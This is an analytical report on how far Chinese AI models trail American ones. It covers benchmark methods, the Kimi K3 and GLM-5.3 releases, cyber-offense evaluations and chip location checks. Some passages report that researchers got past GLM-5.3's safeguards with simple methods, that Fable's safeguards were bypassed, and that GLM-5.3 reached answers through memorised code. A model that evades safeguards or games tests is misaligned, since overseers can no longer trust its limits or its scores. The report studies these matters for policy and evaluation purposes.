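| June 2025 | Sacks: three to six months | Five to eight and a half months (updated R1) |

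These lags are approximate because most of the scores have a margin of error of two or three points, which can change a lag by several months. But they suggest China did not steadily catch up during 2025. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, all from the last four months of the year, each scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. In January 2026 President Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot", while experts told PolitiFact that China was just months behind.

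People with very different estimates of the US lead often wanted the same policy. Schmidt warned against early regulation in 2024, when he thought the lead was long, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. Sacks gave the same warning in 2025, when he thought the lead was short. Toner, Xiao and Ding's case for regulation, however, relied on the length of the lead, so it is weaker if the lead is only a few months.

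### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That December, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

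Neither announcement put the lag in months. CAISI did so on 1 May 2026, when it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together:

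p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures. The method can compare models scored on different tests, because a low score on a hard test may indicate as much ability as a high score on an easy one. It is called "one-parameter" because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty.

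CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points:

460 ÷ 200 = 2.3, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds on any task are therefore about 12.5 times V4's. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a chance of about 93% (12.5 ÷ 13.5). CAISI gave each score a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 10 and 16.

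CAISI estimated the gap in months by plotting the ability of each country's best public models against their release dates and fitting a trend line for each country. It used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

V4 was tested on nine of the benchmarks, in five fields. Two were held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so a developer should not have been able to train a model on them.

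| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
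| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests, including all three in mathematics. But Opus 4.6 scored 999 overall, about 200 points more than V4, because it did much better on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. DeepSeek's report left out all three of these tests, which helps to explain why its results disagreed with CAISI's.

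### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Outsiders cannot fully check a private test such as PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. CAISI had not yet released a full description of the test when it published the V4 results. Private tests are useful because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 44% on PortBench. The score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by about as much, from 73% to 41%, so V4's drop does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained for the public test. PortBench may simply be harder, with weaker models losing the most.

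CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and Lutnick's comment on the 2025 evaluation read like advertising. However, CAISI has published results that don't help American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check its setup.

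A biased tester could also choose tests on which the other side does badly. CAISI replied that it had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped those on which V4 did well. But it could still have chosen a set that favored American models, because it already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek was weakest at software and hacking.

The size of the lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and each test equal weight within its field. If those weights applied to V4's nine tests, the single hacking test and the single abstract reasoning test would each count for a fifth of the result, and PortBench for a tenth. V4 was furthest behind on these three tests, which would together make up half of the result. Someone who mainly needed help with mathematics would find a much shorter lag in the same data.

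Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier study. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is some evidence that CAISI's estimate of eight months was at the high end. DeepSeek's estimate of two months is harder to defend, because it depends on tests that DeepSeek selected.

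### How a lag of eight months can be a gap of 3%

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, published two weeks before DeepSeek's V4, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and described the gap as having "effectively closed" (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reported a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Its estimate was around 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

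A small score gap and a lag of several months can both be correct. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so a test stops separating good models once they all answer nearly every question correctly, which researchers call saturation. Under CAISI's formula, the same 460-point difference in ability can produce a small or large score gap, depending almost entirely on how hard the questions are.

| Chance that V4 succeeds | Chance that GPT-5.5 succeeds | Score gap |
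|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10 points |
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |

Very hard tests also make differences between two models hard to see, since both fail most of the questions. CAISI's Kimi K2 evaluation includes a clear case of saturation on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where DeepSeek's original R1 scored 87.5% and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 90.2%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, R1 scored 25.4% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

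The size of V4's gap also depends on which tests are included. On the six tests where V4 was close to GPT-5.5, V4 averaged 88% and GPT-5.5 averaged 92%, a gap of 4 points. Including hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench lowers the averages to 72% and 87% and widens the gap to 15 points.

Percentages are even harder to interpret when they describe ratings instead of correct answers. Stanford based the comparison in its 2025 edition on Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, with scores in the low thousands. If the 2.7% in the 2026 edition has the same basis, it is about 40 points on a rating of 1,500. Voters would then prefer the American answer about 56% of the time, by the usual chess formula. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, because adding 1,000 points to every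 rating would shrink it without changing how often voters preferred either model.

A score gap also doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI measured their average lag at four months. The index's top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gap would take about seven months to close. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. A strong American release can double the score gap overnight, but it doesn't change the date on which an earlier American model first reached China's present level.

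A few percentage points may make no practical difference to someone summarising a document, but they matter more in long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish the job about 82% of the time, while one that gets 97% right will finish it about 54% of the time.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional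 wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Markets reacted sharply to K3, and ChinaTechNews compared the reaction to the one that followed DeepSeek's R1. US officials raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged copying of American models. Chow described three questions facing Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to persuade other countries to use American AI. Fortune wrote that K3 could support either loosening the rules on American developers so that they could stay ahead or trying harder to hold back Chinese ones.

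K3's early results were very good but uneven. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gave K3 57 points on its main index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came first in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. Its rating of 1,679 was 48 points above Fable 5's, which by the usual formula means people preferred K3's work about 57% of the time. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder). The American and British governments' testers also found K3 well behind the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

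Moonshot's own list of 35 tests made K3 look stronger. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 concerned vision or agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. None tested hacking, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, then calculated K3's lag on two indexes, by finding the American models on either side of it.

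| Index | Nearest American models | Lag from those models | Lag from fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The two indexes disagree partly because more than half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is strong. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand. Epoch AI's method is closer to CAISI's, but it also estimates how sharply scores on each test rise as models become more capable, so tests that separate models well have more influence. For this reason, scaling01 preferred Epoch AI's index. That is sensible for measuring general ability, but someone choosing a model for programming might learn more from the Artificial Analysis index.

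scaling01 had to compute K3's score on Epoch AI's index, because Epoch AI had published only some of its results. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Fable 5 scored 160. thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reached a similar conclusion by judgement, putting K3 at least four months behind and most likely six. Mowshowitz added that each month now contained more progress than before, so a shorter lag might not mean a smaller difference in ability.

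The claim that China had erased the American lead was wrong about general ability, though it was true of front-end coding for a time. The older estimate of a six-to-12-month lag also looks too long for July 2026, at least on tests of public models. The Associated Press reported on 15 September that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

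Estimates still varied widely that autumn. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the lag had been two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months as Washington tightened chip controls and acted against distillation.

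### What unreleased American models change

Nearly all of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. RANE (2026) noted that the rankings that placed K3 near the top left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released publicly. Anthropic had announced a preview on 7 April 2026 and given it to selected organisations. Its own staff had used a version since 24 February.

scaling01 estimated that the Mythos preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, 5.5 points above K3. Adding it does not change K3's lag of about five months. That figure is the time since American models first reached K3's level, and they did so before Mythos. scaling01 called this the backward-looking gap.

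The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach the American level. If the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index continued, a Chinese model would match the Mythos preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% range was roughly nine to 14 months. The lag would therefore be either five months or 11, depending on how it is measured. The longer figure is less certain because it depends on scaling01's estimate of Mythos's score and on a trend that K3's successors could break.

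US government restrictions probably made China look closer in July than it was. According to Fortune, the government had temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It had also told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before a release, which scaling01 thought could hide another month of their lead.

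Chinese companies can also hold models back, so nobody outside the companies knows the true gap between the two countries' best models. For most users, comparing released models is enough. Unreleased models matter more to governments worried about military use and in any contest to automate AI research, because a company can use its best model internally long before selling it.

### Would an American pause let China catch up?

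In late 2026, as in 2023, some American researchers proposed slowing AI development to allow more time for safety work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that the current lag does not show how fast China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and the rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models in research. They thought distillation deserved particular attention because it might contribute a lot and might be preventable.

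Toner, Xiao and Ding had made a similar argument in 2023, comparing Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If that is right, a pause in America would slow China too, but not immediately, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models.

The two ways of measuring the lag also lead to different conclusions about whether China would catch up during an American pause. Suppose American companies had stopped improving their models for six months when K3 came out. Subtracting six months from a five-month lead suggests that China would have caught up before the pause ended in mid-January 2027. On scaling01's trend line, however, Chinese models would still have been about seven weeks short of the Mythos preview when the pause ended, even if it had not slowed them.

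## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the claim that the lead in hacking ability is gone

China's lag in a particular field can be much shorter than its average lag. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in the foreword to their committees' joint report that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, "particularly cybersecurity".

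They based this on two findings about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. An American developer had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The committees wanted the United States to develop its own open-weight alternatives, track where Chinese models are used, and strengthen its defences.

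Four months earlier, the British and American governments' test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had pointed the other way.

### Why hacking ability carries so much weight

An exploit is working code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its makers did not intend, such as let a stranger read private files. A model that writes exploits can help criminals and spies, but also people who test and repair software.

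Britain's AI Security Institute argued in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the length of the American lead matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. A company that keeps its model private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The House chairmen wrote that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

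Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of this kind. After it was announced on 7 April 2026, the organisations with access used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to the Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. If GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, the head start lasted about 20 weeks.

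In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House chairmen wrote that the attacker had used a Chinese tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a good reason to worry about open-weight models, but they are weak evidence about the American lead, because weaker models can also do damage.

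Some people thought the danger was exaggerated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that human researchers could already find many of the flaws that Mythos was finding. It also quoted Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, who thought China lacked the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. Hamal was right that American companies had more chips, but within two months the releases of K3 and GLM-5.3 cast doubt on his low estimate of what Chinese companies could do with fewer.

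### The test of Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its release. Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. The model's score depends on how many of 16 steps towards a complete exploit it achieves.

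Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on the test. Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

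The researchers also had K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. Of the two most reliable American models, one had completed it in six of 10 attempts and the other in seven.

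Because of that single success, TechInformed's headline, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, was much more alarming than Shen's, though both were accurate. The simulated network had no defenders, its designers had deliberately put a route through it, and the test didn't penalize K3 for setting off alarms. The success is evidence that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network after someone had given it a way in, but it doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

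UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because it used only a small set of tests. K3's weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would have got less help with an attack from the same models.

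The assessment did not say how many months K3 lagged, but other results from July allow a rough estimate. CAISI had just found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so it was probably no more than about five months behind. K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models because they had improved so quickly since February. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

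### GLM-5.3 and Zhipu's own scores

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 and decided to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Zhipu had an interest in making the model sound powerful. Baptista and Chen of Reuters wrote that Zhipu presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have access to such tools.

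Zhipu's scores, published with the model as *GLM-5.3*, fit the Axios headline for one kind of task but not for another.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved within six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

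GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym is weak evidence that the American lead is gone. Its lead over Fable 5 is less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance in a single run of 1,507 tasks. The test also no longer separates models well, since even GLM-5.2 came within seven points of Fable 5. On the two tests of building exploits, both American models were far ahead.

The ExploitGym results may also exaggerate how much better GLM-5.3 is than K3. Zhipu based the six-hour limit partly on each model's normal writing speed, about 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so GLM-5.3 could produce almost three times as much text before its time ran out. The test is a fair way to compare how much work the models can do in six hours, but it is less useful for comparing their skill.

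GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributed all of the improvement to post-training. It also wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. If the improvement did come entirely from post-training, Zhipu more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without paying to pre-train a new model. A measurement of China's lag can therefore be out of date a month later.

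### The outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, but estimated that the model trailed the leading American models by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. The House chairmen quoted the first finding in their foreword but left out the four-month estimate, which would have supported their claim because it is less than six months.

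On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured 52.1%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 gained the ability to run any code on seven of the 41 tasks. K3 had managed none in July, and the leading American models had managed about 20.

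In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8%, well below GLM-5.2. It had never submitted its work for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the researchers changed three settings that controlled how the model received and kept its earlier reasoning, the score rose to 52.1%. A low score for a Chinese model can therefore come from an unsuitable set-up. The set-up is probably not the main reason for K3's low score in July, because K3 also did much worse than the American models in Zhipu's ExploitGym results.

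High scores can also mislead, because the flaws used in ExploitBench are public and a model may remember them from training. In a separate test, the security company Irregular examined whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this result does not show that GLM-5.3's scores are more inflated than theirs.

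Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment. The two sets of attacks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Completing an attack at least once is also weak evidence of how often GLM-5.3 would succeed.

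In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes. The researchers work for Epoch AI, which does not sell a competing model. Their experiment is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous in practice, but it doesn't measure how far the model is behind American ones.

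### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

The House chairmen relied most on a finding by Fasano and colleagues. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne. The researchers also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple methods that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results. The contrast between the two companies' safeguards helps it advertise Claude, and a narrow lead supports its case for tighter chip controls. Anthropic also chose the attacks used on its own product. But it restricts access to Mythos partly because of the model's unusual abilities, and it gains little commercially by announcing that a free model can do almost as well. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build serious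 exploits, so the evidence for that part of the finding does not come only from Anthropic.

The "five months" in the House report should be read with caution. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before, although it was closer to six. But the date Anthropic published its test does not affect the lag. GLM-5.3 was announced a little over four months after Mythos Preview, which agrees with CAISI's estimate. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos, gives more than five and a half months. Both counts treat 12% and 14% as equal, so the true lag on this test may be slightly longer.

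### Why July and September produced different headlines

CAISI published its assessments of K3 and GLM-5.3 exactly eight weeks apart, and the change between them partly reflected a real difference between the models. GLM-5.3, which came from a different company, was much better at building exploits than K3, even though K3 was only a month older.

The choice of American model made at least as much difference. In July, UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the best American models they could test. In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April. If Anthropic had used newer models, the article might have resembled the July one, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 20 points above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own table. UK AISI and CAISI might have reported that China had nearly caught up if they had compared K3 with American models from February.

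The tests also measured different things. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress on 41 flaws in one program, while Anthropic's percentages count only working exploits. The network that K3 attacked required a long series of correct decisions. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but almost seven on simulated networks. AISI treated the network figure as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. It also could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

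### How the claim compares with the measured lags

Epoch AI's estimate is the main evidence against the House claim. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index that combines several hacking tests, but finds that closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

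| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, counting between announcements | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | A little over 4 months |
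| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The chairmen's claim about cybersecurity has held up if it means that the United States can no longer count on a six-month lead. Two government bodies measured shorter lags, and a planner who needs six months to repair important systems cannot safely rely on Barry's figure alone. "No longer" is also fair, since a six-month lead was a reasonable assumption for most of 2025. However, the change came before GLM-5.3. CAISI estimated the lag at about four months in both June and August 2026, so Chinese models had kept pace with very rapid American progress but had not gained on it.

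The evidence contradicts the stronger claim, that the American lead in hacking is gone. American models did much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits and carrying out long attacks, and every estimate puts the lag at four months or more. The low estimate of Chinese hacking ability that many readers took from the K3 test was right about K3, but it was out of date within a month, when another Chinese company had a model that scored more than 20 points higher.

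The chairmen also wrote of "critical areas of national security" in general, but both findings they cited concerned hacking. AISI warned that its results could not be used to judge other abilities, and CAISI's tests support the warning. In those tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, where it matched a GPT-5.2 model from December 2025. Hacking was instead among the weakest subjects for DeepSeek's V4, which was about eight months behind overall.

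GLM-5.3 was just as uneven outside hacking. In the scores Zhipu published, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks graded by Artificial Analysis. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests difficult work at a computer's command line, it scored 28.3%, compared with 33.7% for Fable 5 and 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Post-training can raise one skill quickly while leaving others further behind, so a lag of four or five months in building exploits cannot be used to estimate the lag in science, military planning or AI research.

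## Evidence that could settle the open claims

Several claims about Chinese AI are still open because nobody has collected the evidence that would decide them, or because a company or government hasn't published it. Better counts could show how many chips smugglers have moved, and better tests could narrow the range of estimates for the capability lag. Copying and Beijing's aims are harder to investigate because much of the evidence is in China.

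### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. The chip's reply includes a coded proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would be less useful, because its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

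Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × delay in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within about 1,000 km of the server. That rules out China, since Hainan, its southernmost province, is almost twice as far away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location because a busy network in Malaysia can cause the same delay as the distance to Shenzhen. The method is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out.

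Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers had already demonstrated location checks on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, but CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The CSET paper recommended timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and warned that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses.

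The secret key that proves a chip's identity is stored on the chip, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract it. A device in Malaysia could then use the key to answer location checks meant for a chip in China. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, which should be harder to copy.

An article in Tech Policy Press objected that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, so location checks cannot measure how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. They also cannot locate a smuggled chip if its owner never lets it respond to the check.

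### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, the day before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, described the requirement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

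Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. They are also a poor sample for estimating smuggling, because customers with something to hide had more reason to avoid the tool before Nvidia required it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results. CSET recommended that an independent organisation certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers that do the checking.

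The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. By July, senators planned to add it to their defence bill, according to a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December, Faisal reported, but the act was not law as of 5 December.

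Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose timed signals or accept periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text does not require these audits to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support the objection.

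If Congress passes the act this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. It would provide much better evidence about future smuggling than about the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

### Comparing chips sold with chips installed

Auditors can look for the older chips by visiting each buyer's data centres and checking the chips there against the manufacturer's list of serial numbers for that buyer. They should read each running chip's identity electronically, since smugglers can move labels between servers. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was a partial audit of this kind.

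Auditors cannot visit every buyer, and a random sample could mislead them because a few large schemes may account for most smuggling. If five of 1,000 buyers run large schemes and auditors visit 100 buyers at random, they have about a 59% chance of missing all five. A better plan would be to visit all the largest buyers and a random sample of the rest.

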